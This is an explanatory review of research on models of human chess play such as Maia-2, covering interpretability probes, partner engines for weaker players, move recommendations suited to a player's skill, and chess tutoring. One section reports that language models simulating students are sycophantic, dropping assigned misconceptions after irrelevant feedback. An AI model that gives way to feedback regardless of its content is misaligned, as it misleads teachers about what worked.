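Playing like a novice and knowing only what a novice knows are hard to tell apart in a language model acting as a novice, because nobody can measure exactly what skill level it is imitating or list what it knows. Maia-2 makes the distinction much easier to study. The researchers could keep the board and the network's weights fixed and change only the rating input, which they set to the same value for both players. The rules of chess determine whether a knight is under attack, and an engine can identify the best move.

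### A million blunders that disappear at higher ratings

The researchers ran Maia-2 at all 11 rating settings on Lichess positions that already had Stockfish evaluations. They found 2.28 million transitional positions, where Maia-2 switches from a wrong move to the best one as the rating rises. They kept the 1,147,280 in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder at the lowest setting.

They then wrote a program to check each board for 172 concepts, each a yes-or-no fact about the current position. Of these, 128 concern threats to a piece on a particular square. The rest cover king and queen safety, forks, pins, open files, possible captures and similar features. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rated prediction failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-rated prediction handled correctly, so the list covers what goes wrong in most of these blunders.

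The definitions are fairly crude. A piece counts as threatened only if it has more attackers than defenders. A rook attacked by a pawn and defended once therefore does not count, even though its owner is about to lose a rook for a pawn.

### Testing for less knowledge

To find out whether Maia-2 still holds these facts at low ratings, the researchers used linear probes, a method borrowed from earlier work on AlphaZero. They summarised the network's internal state after each of its two attention blocks as a list of 1,024 numbers, z. A probe estimates the probability that a concept is present as

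p = σ(w · z + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe this simple can do little reasoning of its own, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the work.

Each combination of concept, rating setting and block had its own probe. The researchers trained and tested the probes on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

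The network also stores the concepts in nearly the same form at every rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, without retraining. H1 predicts that the concepts will be harder to read at low ratings, but these 172 are barely harder to read there.

Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. Its encoder processes the board before the ratings enter the network, and each attention block then adds to the encoder's output instead of replacing it. Information that the encoder extracts will therefore tend to remain at any rating. Maia-3 receives the ratings together with the board, so repeating the experiment on it would be a harder test of H2.

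### Recovering the better move

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network could have used it to choose a better move. The researchers therefore tried to get good moves from the internal states produced at low rating settings. They retrained the output layer to pick the best move at every rating setting and froze the rest of the network. The output layer converts the final internal state into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the parameters.

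As a toy example, suppose the internal state includes a number t, which is 1 when the knight is under attack, and a number u, which grows with the rating. The output layer scores the knight's retreat as t + 2u and a tempting attack as 2.

| | t | u | Original score for the retreat | Score with t given three times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| High rating | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

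The original layer scores the attack higher at the low rating and the retreat higher at the high rating, although a probe would detect the threat equally well at both. A layer that gives t more weight scores the retreat higher at both ratings. New weights could not have helped if the low-rated state contained no trace of the threat.

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. They also tried feature steering, which changes Maia-2's internal activity directly and leaves its weights alone. For this they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity as 16,384 features, of which only a few are active at a time. They found the features most closely associated with a concept, made them 2 to 20 times stronger and fed the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen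 features. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions held out from training.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
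| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first column is low at the bottom of the scale because the researchers selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting, so it does not show how often the model makes mistakes in general.

Retraining the output layer removed most of the gap between low and high ratings. At the settings where the original model still chose wrong moves, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. Steering closed less of the gap. Steering with random features did almost nothing, so the improvement came from the concepts rather than from disturbing the network. Steering changed probe accuracy by less than a percentage point on average, which suggests that it changed how much the concepts affected the choice of move without adding much new information about them.

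The retrained layers might have memorised how to correct low-rated states, so the researchers trained another set using only states from the highest rating setting. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time on states from settings below 1200.

The layers have a large advantage over the original model, because the researchers trained and tested each one only on positions where its concept was present and the best move dealt with it. This is a little like a coach saying "look at your knight" before the player moves. On positions involving other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original Maia-2 at every setting from 1200 up. In the toy example, a layer that gives t three times the weight would also rescue the knight when it should be delivering checkmate. So the 82.8% means that the low-rated Maia-2 contains the facts needed for the right move, if something makes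 the network give them more weight. It doesn't mean that the network also contains a strong all-round player.

The success of the retrained layer also doesn't show where Maia-2 normally adapts to skill. The original output layer never receives the ratings and is the same at every setting, so if the model picks different moves for the same board, that layer must be receiving a different internal state. The adaptation must therefore start earlier, in the attention blocks where the ratings enter, and it must change parts of the state other than the 172 concepts, like u in the toy example. The researchers say that H2 may not be the only mechanism.

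### Knowledge that does change with rating

In their original Maia-2 paper, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the model using 500,000 positions and found that some of its knowledge varied with the rating setting. The probes estimated Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and its assessment of how well placed White's pieces were. These estimates became more accurate as the rating setting rose, in both middlegames and endgames.

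Other concepts stayed flat in the same study, including whether the player has both bishops, can capture the queen or can capture something on the square d3. All three are among the 172 concepts in the later study, so the two studies' results agree where they overlap.

The difference is probably that an evaluation requires weighing many facts against one another. If a low rating makes Maia-2 give less weight to a threat, as H2 proposes, its evaluation will differ more from Stockfish's even though its internal state still contains every individual fact. Training could have a similar effect, because Maia-2 uses the same internal state to forecast the result of the game. Stockfish's evaluation is less useful for that forecast when weak players are likely to fail to win from a winning position.

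It would be just as reasonable to say that judging a position is a kind of knowledge, and that Maia-2 has less of it at low ratings. Much of what a club player lacks is this kind of knowledge. She can see that her knight is under attack but not that her position will be hopeless after queens are exchanged. Jiao and colleagues wanted labels that a program could read off the board, so they left out anything that depends on future moves. Their results therefore count against H1 for simple facts but leave it open for judgement and planning.

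Litman's results for knight forks, in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, help explain why Maia-3's computation moves into deeper layers as the rating rises. One attention head in the third layer, which seems to pick out valuable pieces standing near each other, contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in the sixth and eighth layers became four to eight times as influential between ratings of 700 and 2500, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them mostly links a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack it and another piece at once. Litman interprets this only tentatively, but the basic facts seem to be available at every rating while the more specialised work of finding the fork grows with skill, which would be a mixture of H1 and H2.

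None of these experiments measured what human beginners know. A person rated 1100 could presumably count the pieces attacking her knight if asked, and might find many of the missed moves after a hint. If so, Maia-2 resembles her more closely than the paper's title, *Playing Dumb*, implies. Testing this would require showing people the same positions and asking about the same concepts.

### Whether Maia shares human blind spots

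Researchers can also check whether the model shares biases that chess writers have documented in people. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) takes such biases from *Invisible Chess Moves*, a book about good moves that people tend to miss. According to the book, players look for captures and checks before quieter moves, and favour what chess clubs teach, such as castling early and bringing out their pieces. They also prefer moving forward to moving back, and pay more attention to the centre than to the edges.

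Shoresh and Loewenstein collected 10,000 positions in which the Maia 1900 network and a Leela network recommended different moves. Maia captured, checked and castled more often than Leela, moved its knights, bishops and queen more often, and played fewer moves on the flanks. But it played backward moves no less often than Leela, so it did not show one of the best-known human blind spots.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. It compares Maia with Leela, not people, so it can't show whether Maia captures as often as a person would or more often. It covers only one rating level, well above a beginner's. The claim about backward moves is that people overlook *good* retreats, which is different from retreating rarely. A better test would take positions where the best move is a retreat and compare how often Maia and players of the same rating miss it.

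### Language models as weak students

Maia-2 at least makes mistakes at roughly the right level. General-purpose language models often don't when prompted to act as a weak student, because the prompt doesn't remove their ability to solve the problem. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, measured the effect on science questions from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The weakest third of real students answered 22% of the questions correctly. A language model imitating those students answered 78% to 83% correctly, depending on how much detail about them the prompt included.

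The researchers then changed the task from acting as a student to predicting her answers. Their system describes the student in the third person, predicts what she is likely to understand and where she will go wrong, and then writes her answer. It scored 15% for the weakest third and matched the middle third exactly, at 39%. Without the step that predicts the student's knowledge, the average for all students rose from 38% to 80%, even though the system still had a full description of each one.

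This suggests that a student model is not necessarily worse for knowing more than the student. In one of the researchers' examples, a child walks somewhere at 10 metres a minute and back at 15, and has to find the average speed. The answer is 12. The system correctly predicted that the child would get it wrong, and its guess at the child's answer was 12.5, the average of the two speeds. A model that understands the problem can better predict where the child will go wrong. Maia-2 also predicts instead of acting, and has the advantage of training on millions of real games. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, likewise found that training on real students' dialogues worked much better than prompting, though still not well.

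Conversation makes the problem worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 practice lessons between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, each with at least one lapse from the pupil's assigned knowledge. In more than half of the lapses in the subtraction and science lessons, the pupil knew too much. The researchers later gave the same model the teachers' questions from such lapses. In subtraction, it knew too much again in 62% of cases when it saw only the question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. More reasoning effort did not reliably help.

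Simulated students also give up their mistakes too easily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026) reports that they correct an assigned misconception about as often when the feedback addresses a different misconception, or only says the answer is wrong, as when it addresses the assigned one. A teacher practising on them would think that irrelevant explanations had worked.

One can build a student that fits H1 by removing the knowledge from a model. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) made a model forget some Python concepts. Its answers were more like a novice's than those of prompted models, and it recovered part of what it had lost when taught. Nobody has yet shown that it forgets and relearns the way a real novice learns, but a teacher could at least try out a lesson on it.

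### What a teacher can learn from the model

Yuan and colleagues distinguish between simulating a student's performance and simulating her learning. Maia-2 simulates performance, so a teacher can use it to predict which mistake players rated 1100 are likely to make in a position, roughly how many will make it, and at what rating most players find the right move. These predictions can be checked against real games, so using them doesn't require the network's internal knowledge to match the players'.

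Maia-2 can't simulate learning, because raising its rating setting makes it imitate a different group of players. A teacher can't explain pins to Maia-2 and then see whether it stops falling into them. Yuan and colleagues reserve their highest grade of simulated student for models that match real learners in both how they perform and how they change, and Maia-2 matches them only in how they perform.

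The model also can't show why a particular student went wrong. Suppose she missed a threat to her knight. A developer could set Maia-2 to her rating and use a probe to check whether the threat appears in its internal state, but the probe would almost always find it, at any rating. A tutoring program that relied on the probe would therefore conclude that she had seen almost every threat she missed. It would do better to show her the position again and ask which of her pieces are under attack. If she points to the knight straight away, she probably needs to get into the habit of checking for threats before she moves. If she doesn't, she needs practice in spotting them.

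## Choosing moves a weaker player can follow

A tutor that uses a model of human play to predict a student's moves may have reason to recommend different moves than an engine would. An engine evaluates a move based on the best play that could follow, whereas the tutor can evaluate it based on what the student is likely to do next.

Suppose a weaker player has two promising moves. Move A starts an attack that works only if she finds a precise follow-up, while move B leads to a simpler position where the right plan is easier to see.

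| Move | Expected score with the right follow-up | Chance she finds it | Expected score otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.65 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.625 |

The average for A is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, and for B it is 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.625. An engine would recommend A, because 0.80 is higher than 0.65, although B gives her nearly twice the expected score. The right advice changes with the player's chance of finding A's follow-up. If that chance is p, A is worth 0.20 + 0.60p, so if B is still worth 0.625, A becomes the better choice once p is above about 71%.

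In general, the value of move a to a particular player is

Q_H(a) = Σ π_H(b | a) Q_H(a, b)

where b runs over the moves she might play on her next turn, π_H(b | a) is the human-play model's probability for each, and Q_H(a, b) is her expected score after playing a and then b. (A full calculation also averages over the opponent's replies.) An engine takes the largest of these values instead of their average. Each Q_H(a, b) is itself an average over the moves after that, so small chances of error build up over a long plan. In the bishop-and-knight ending they probably build up to a draw for most club players.

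A network trained to predict the results of human games can estimate this average without the tutor working through every branch, because those results already reflect the players' later mistakes.

### Where an engine's values mislead

Even a quiet position that an engine rates as equal can favour one side in human games. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, analysed 16.1 million occurrences in Lichess games of 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluates as within 10 centipawns of equality. After allowing for the players' ratings and the time control, a typical position still favoured one side by about two percentage points.

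To check that this was not chance, Park split the accounts into two separate groups. Among positions from the same opening, the imbalance in one group predicted the imbalance in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean that it carried over in full and 0 not at all. The side that did worse also spent longer thinking, which suggests that it had the harder position to play. Park doesn't claim that the positions themselves cause the imbalance, because people choose their openings, and those who enter a line may know it better than their opponents.

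A strong engine's advice can also be poor when weaker players have to carry it out. Shoresh and Loewenstein formed a team from Maia 1900 and a Leela network of similar strength, both playing without search. When the two picked different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish.

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
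| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, Stockfish manager at depth 1 | 0.478 |
| Team, best Stockfish manager (depths up to 15) | 0.501 |
| Team, manager trained on the team's results | 0.544 |

The Stockfish manager at depth 15 would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself, but as a manager it did hardly better than at depth 1, because it chose moves as if it would play the rest of the game. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the curse of knowledge. The trained manager received the position but not the two candidate moves, yet it beat every Stockfish manager, apparently by learning when each player could be trusted.

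The trained manager lost this advantage when the researchers gave Maia a stronger Leela partner. Stockfish was the better manager when the gap in strength between these partners was smallest. When the gap was larger, neither manager's team played better than Leela alone. A manager that models its players is therefore not always better than a stronger chess engine.

### Team games with a weaker partner

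Hamade and colleagues set out to build what they call skill-compatible engines, whose moves a weaker player could follow up. They used two team games in which a strong program and Maia 1100 shared one side against Leela and another copy of Maia 1100. Their version of Leela was small but still superhuman, with an estimated rating of about 3050.

In the stochastic tag team, a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it, and the two cannot consult. The strong partner must therefore leave positions that Maia can handle if it moves next. In hand and brain, a variant popular with grandmasters and amateurs, the strong partner is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the hand and chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often makes choices that are not the best but suit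 his partner better.

The researchers built three kinds of strong partner. The *tree* agent is Maia 1100 with Monte Carlo tree search. It looks ahead using only Maia's policy and values, so it prefers lines that work when everyone plays like Maia.

The *expector* agent calculates an average like the one for moves A and B. In the tag team, it takes five candidate moves, simulates the next two half-moves under all four possible results of the coin flips, and chooses the move with the highest average win probability. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece. Both calculations require models of the other players and a strong engine to evaluate the resulting positions.

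The *attuned* agent is a copy of Leela trained further on games between Leela–Maia teams. It needed only 10,000 of these games, from which it has to learn how a weak partner affects the result.

The table shows the share of points each program won. A score of 50% means the program did as well as Leela in the same role. The last column gives the results of the tag-team versions in ordinary chess, without partners.

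| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents were better partners than Leela, though much worse chess players. Weaker play alone doesn't make a program a better partner. Maia (bottom row) is also weaker than Leela and is as similar to its partner as a program can be, yet it did far worse than Leela in both games.

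The tag-team expector accepts slightly weaker moves of its own in exchange for better moves from its partner. It lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of win probability per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela, while the Maia on its team lost 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. On average, the expector therefore gave up 0.21 points on each of its own moves and gained 0.84 on each of its partner's. For all three agents, the difference between the two Maias was largest in winning positions, where a weak player has the most win probability to lose.

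The attuned agent is another case in which greater strength came with lower compatibility. Hamade and colleagues trained it to imitate both Leela's and Maia's moves from the team games, and expected the Maia moves to weaken it. When they left those moves out, the agent did get stronger, scoring 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but it got worse as a tag-team partner, scoring 52%.

### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

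A strong program can raise its team's score by making the game easier for its partner or harder for the weak player on the opposing team. Only the first resembles tutoring, so it matters how much of the agents' success came from each.

In the tag team, the expector both led the opposing Maia into mistakes and helped its own partner avoid them. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more per move right after the expector's moves than right after moves by the expector's partner. The Maia opposing Leela lost 0.27 points less after Leela's moves than after moves by Leela's partner, so Leela's moves set no traps of this kind. The expector's partner also lost less when the expector, rather than the partner itself, had made the team's previous move. The difference was 1.88 points if the opposing Leela had moved in between and 0.61 points if the opposing Maia had.

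Hamade and colleagues then built a version of the expector that could only trick and another that could only help. The first looked one half-move ahead, at the opponent's reply. The second looked two half-moves ahead but assumed that Leela would always make the reply, so it did not choose moves to set traps. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%. Tricking is probably easier because it takes effect on the next move, whereas the opponent's reply can undo any help.

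In hand and brain, the tree agent was the best brain, although its choices made its hand's moves slightly worse on average. It did better than Leela partly by causing its opponents to make errors. When it made Maia switch to a different type of piece and Maia found the intended move, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela.

A student who followed this kind of advice would win more games against opponents at her own level, some of them through traps. Her results might suffer against stronger players who did not fall for those traps. A tutor could guard against this by calculating each move's value against both an opponent at her level and a much stronger one, and being wary of moves that are good only against the weaker opponent.

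### When the model of the partner is wrong

All these agents had an accurate model of their partner, which a tutor never has. To see how much this mattered, the researchers built agents for one Maia network and tested them with another.

| Strong partner | Built for 1100, tag team with 1900 | Built for 1900, tag team with 1100 | Built for 1100, hand and brain with 1900 | Built for 1900, hand and brain with 1100 |
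|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 41.5% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Expector | 53.0% | 55.0% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Attuned | 51.5% | 52.0% | 37.5% | 54.0% |

The agents that overestimated their partner still beat Leela every time, though usually by less than agents built for that partner. The agents that underestimated their partner lost to Leela in three of six cases. The researchers suspect that these agents play worse moves to exploit a weak player, and that the moves fail against a stronger one. If a tutor is unsure of a student's level, it is probably safer to guess too high than too low.

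An expector built for one partner did poorly with another of the same strength but a very different style. The researchers weakened Stockfish until it played at the strength of Maia 1100, then used it in Maia's place. The expector built for Maia scored 44% with the weakened Stockfish. An expector built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it but 43.5% with Maia.

Differences between people were less of an obstacle. In tests with 23 networks fine-tuned on the games of individual Lichess players, the expector had only the generic Maia nearest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23. With two other players, replacing the generic Maia with the player's personal network raised the expector's score from 57% to 68% and from 53% to 66.5%. These gains are surprisingly large, given how little a player's identity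 improves move prediction, but the expector had an exact copy of its partner. A model of a real student would be much less exact.

Hamade and colleagues did not test the agents with human partners. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain with Maia, but this was an ordinary Maia that made no allowance for its partner. The researchers studied when players would switch between hand and brain, so the results don't show whether a skill-compatible partner would have helped them.

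### How much one recommendation is worth

In April 2026, Narayanan and colleagues released a study that tested the idea on people. They asked which single move an assistant should make for a player who must then play the rest of the game alone.

They began by training a Leela network further on 256 million positions from Lichess Blitz games, with ratings spread evenly from 400 to 2800. Given the player's rating, the network predicts her next move and also V_H(s), her expected score from position s if nobody helps her. The gain from making her play move a is then

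Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

Suppose the student, without advice, would play A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time, and a poor move with an expected score of 0.30 the other 20%. Her expected score would be 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 0.42. Making her play B would raise it by 0.20. Making her play A, the engine's choice, would lower it by 0.07, so she would do better without the engine's advice.

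The researchers call their strategy Valuemax because it picks the move with the highest Q_H. If the assistant can step in only once, and the model of the player is correct, no other move can do better on average in that position. In a live game, the assistant would also have to decide whether to intervene now or wait for a position where it might gain more. The study did not test a method for making that decision.

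The first simulations used 100,000 positions from real games at each of five ratings, from 800 to 2400. From each position, the program made the human player's actual move, Stockfish's move or Valuemax's move, then played out the game 64 times with the human-play model on both sides. Valuemax had the highest win rate at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but about 0.3 points for those rated 2400, who can follow up an engine's moves more often.

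These simulations favour Valuemax, since the same model chose its moves and then played the games. They show that the method works for players who behave exactly like the model. The gains were still small, so in a randomly chosen position it usually makes little difference to the result whether a player gets Stockfish's move or one that suits her.

Narayanan and colleagues also simulated whole games in which the assistant could step in whenever the predicted gain passed a threshold. For players rated 800, Valuemax did better than Stockfish even when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did better only when the assistant made up to about 5% of them. As the assistant makes more of the moves, Stockfish's assumption of strong follow-up play becomes more accurate, while Valuemax still plans for a person who no longer makes most of them.

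### A test with 20 players

The differences were so small that testing the strategies on real people in ordinary positions would have taken tens of thousands of games. The researchers instead looked for positions where the difference should be large. At each of the five ratings, they randomly selected 20 positions in which, by the model's estimate, Valuemax's move was at least 20 percentage points better than both Stockfish's move and the typical human choice.

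Twenty members of local chess clubs took part, with ratings from 800 to 2400 after adjusting for the different scales of Lichess and Chess.com. Each person played 30 games from positions chosen for roughly their level, ten after each kind of move. The move had already been made when the game began, and the player continued against the human-play model, with three minutes on the clock and two more seconds per move.

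Players rated below 2000 got significantly better results with Valuemax than with either alternative. In the lowest group, rated 800–1600, the win rate with Valuemax was more than 35 percentage points higher than with Stockfish. That group had seven players and about 70 games for each kind of move, so chance alone would typically shift the difference by around 8 points. Players rated above 2000 did equally well with Valuemax and Stockfish.

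The model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points at every level, but it overestimated how well weak players would cope after Stockfish's moves and underestimated how well strong players would. Other models of human play have similar errors in playing strength, and Narayanan and colleagues note that strong players are especially hard to model. A tutor using Valuemax should therefore be most useful to beginners and weaker club players. For an expert, plain Stockfish might work as well.

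The figure of 35 points shows that the model can find positions in which a club player is much better off with a move that Stockfish rates lower. It doesn't measure the benefit of the model's advice in general, because the researchers selected the positions for a large predicted gain. The modest gains in the simulations suggest that such positions don't come up very often in a game.

The study also does not establish why the moves helped. The opponent played at about the player's own level, so some of Valuemax's moves may have worked by provoking mistakes, as the expector's did. Nobody in the study had to accept advice, either, and a student may reject an unfamiliar move or play it without understanding the plan behind it.

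### Scoring better and learning

A move that suits a player's weaknesses does not necessarily reduce them. If a tutor always steers the student towards move B, the student will never practise the attack that follows move A, and her chance of finding the follow-up may stay at 25%. In the published version of their paper, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could hold back long-term development by keeping players out of positions they would learn from.

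Suppose that ten attempts at move A raised her success rate with it from 25% to 90%. A would then be worth 0.74 points to her, 0.115 more than B. During the ten attempts, her expected score would be up to 0.275 points lower per game than with B, or up to 2.75 points lower in total. She would make this up after about 24 more games in which the choice arose. If she made the ten attempts in practice games, where the result doesn't matter, she would be ahead from the first game that counted. Valuemax would recommend B throughout the ten attempts because it counts only the current game and treats her skill as fixed.

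The distinction matters even more in chess because players may not take advice during a rated game. A recommendation a player receives in practice or while reviewing a game can improve her later results only if she remembers something from it.

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani measured both performance and learning in a 12-week experiment with chess clubs. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants all had at least a year of training and about half were 18 or under. Participants trained against an engine set to their level. According to the project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone received alerts that a position contained an important opportunity, without being told the move. Feedback afterwards confirmed that they had found the move or showed what they had missed. A randomly chosen group also had a button that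 revealed the best move at any time.

The players with the button did better in training games and worse when tested without help. Their performance improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, compared with 64% for the others, according to Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. They asked for about five moves a game in the first week and 11 in the last. Asking for help did harm in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference in trivial or hopelessly hard ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the gap was still there weeks after the training ended.

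Some of the gap may be because the players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. Many of them said using it made the training less rewarding. The experiment also had no group without any AI help, so it can't show how much players learned from the alerts themselves.

The button revealed the engine's best move, and nobody has run the same experiment with moves chosen to suit the player. A player might learn more from such moves because she could follow the plan behind them. They might equally do the same harm, because she still wouldn't be finding the move herself. A tutor could avoid that risk by using a model like Valuemax's to decide when to alert her, then letting her find the move.

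Researchers could also, at least in principle, train an assistant to improve learning directly. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attempt outside chess that used records of people working with AI help to train some assistants for accurate decisions and others for learning. Learning proved harder to improve than accuracy, and people with the learning-focused assistants made significant gains only some of the time. A chess version would need records of the help each player received and how well she later played without it. The public Lichess games that made Maia possible show how players' results change over time, but not what anyone taught them.

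## Lessons and explanations fitted to the learner

A tutor that lets a student find the move still has to decide which positions to give her and what to say afterwards. A model of human play can help it choose positions by comparing players at her level with slightly stronger ones.

### Choosing what to teach

Suppose a tutor is considering three positions as lessons for a player rated 1200. The tutor uses the model to predict how often players rated 1200 and 1400 find the best move in each, and an engine to estimate how much missing that move would worsen the player's position.

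| Best move | Chance at 1200 | Chance at 1400 | Difference | Expected score lost by missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and rook | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Recapture of a queen | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Bishop sacrifice with a long follow-up | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The fork is the best lesson. Most players at her level miss it and most players 200 points higher find it, so it is probably within her reach. She almost certainly already knows to recapture the queen, and hardly anyone rated 1400 finds the sacrifice. If she had missed both the fork and the sacrifice in one game, an engine would rank missing the sacrifice as the worse error, because it lowered the evaluation of her position more.

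Multiplying the difference by the points lost by missing the move gives the expected gain from a lesson. If she caught up with players rated 1400, she would gain 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 points each time she met a position like the fork, 0.025 for the sacrifice and 0.018 for the recapture. The 0.025 is generous, since it assumes she would follow up the sacrifice correctly. The tutor should also consider how often an idea comes up. A large difference in the bishop-and-knight ending would matter little to her results, because the ending is rare. The sacrifice may become a good lesson later, if players rated 1800 find it much more often than players rated 1600.

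Exact positions rarely recur, so a lesson must teach an idea that carries over to other positions. A tutor could therefore average the difference over many positions that call for a knight fork. Averaging also guards against errors in the model. A tutor that picks the single largest difference out of thousands tends to choose a position where the model has exaggerated it.

Real differences over 200 rating points are probably much smaller than 0.40. In the checkmate puzzle that Tang and colleagues used to illustrate Maia-2, the predicted chance of finding the mate rises by only 0.23 between ratings of 1100 and 1900. Johnson's puzzle tests suggest that Maia-2 also understates how much tactical skill improves with rating, so a tutor relying on it could overlook good lessons.

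The method has a more basic problem that a more accurate model would not fix. The difference of 0.40 is between two groups of players, but the tutor needs to know how one player will change. Suppose half the players now rated 1200 will eventually reach 1400, and 55% of them already find the fork, compared with 15% of the other half. The average is 35%, as in the table. If 75% of the improvers find the fork once they reach 1400, they have gained 20 percentage points, and the other 20 points of the difference were there before they improved.

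Developers could model individual improvement more closely by following the same Lichess accounts as their ratings rise. That still wouldn't show that a lesson on forks works, since the players may have improved by playing another thousand games. Finding out would require giving the lesson to a randomly chosen group of players and later comparing their test results with those of players who did not get it.

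### What the Maia platform shows a player

A student can already see the comparison between ratings on a website. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) announced the site, which entered beta that July and shows Maia-2's predictions beside Stockfish's evaluations. She can load one of her own games, step through it and try other moves. For each position, a graph shows how likely players at different ratings are to choose each candidate move. In the example, the line for the fork would climb steeply between 1200 and 1400, while the line for the sacrifice would stay near the bottom.

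A "blunder meter" shows how often players at a chosen rating make good, okay and bad moves in a position, which indicates how difficult it is for them. A scatter plot called the move map plots each move's popularity against its quality. Popular bad moves are likely errors, so the student can look for these traps even in positions where she happened to play correctly.

The site also offers drills on openings the student picks. Each drill starts where the opening ends, so she practises the transition to the middlegame against a Maia opponent. Afterwards the site reviews her critical decisions, grades each move and estimates the rating level she played at. This estimate must be rough after a short drill, because in most positions Maia-2 predicts the same move for players of very different ratings.

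On the puzzle page, the analysis tools appear once the learner has solved a puzzle or given up, and she can then play on from the position. Anderson's post announcing the open beta, *Show HN*, describes the puzzles as curated with Maia. It also lists hand and brain with Maia as a partner, and a game in which users guess which player in a real chess game is the bot.

The site has since widened its range of ratings. Maia Chess's current home page, *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, says Maia can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. This could help beginners most, because the published Maia-2 doesn't distinguish between the weakest players.

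Anderson had earlier proposed a more personal approach in University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*: a model of an individual player that points out "mistakes you make so often that it correctly guesses you will do it again". Such mistakes would make good lessons because repeated correct predictions suggest a habit. The tools in version 1 work from a rating instead and mostly leave the student to decide which errors to study.

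The only randomised trial of Maia-2 with human players measured how often they asked for a rematch. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned people who challenged their bots on Lichess to play either Maia-1 or Maia-2. The rematch rate was 41.2% against Maia-2 and 40.3% against Maia-1. A difference that small would need roughly 23,000 games against each bot to be statistically significant.

The researchers present this result as evidence of engagement, but it does not measure learning. A player may want a rematch because she enjoyed the game, wants revenge for a loss, or found the bot easy to beat. Both bots were models of human play, so the trial could not show whether people prefer such models to a weakened engine. Tang and colleagues left developing teaching tools to later work and wrote that Maia-2 cannot currently replace skilled human coaches.

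A search found no trials that measured what players learn from a human-play model. Nobody seems to have tested whether players who use the Maia platform improve more than players who spend the same time with an ordinary engine.

### An experiment with forks and pins

Once the tutor has chosen the fork as a lesson, it has to explain the move, and there is some evidence that the content of the explanation affects how people play afterwards. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, recruited online workers in the United States who knew the rules of chess. The participants solved up to ten practice puzzles on forks and pins, then five test puzzles without help. When someone made a wrong move in practice, a chat box recommended the right one.

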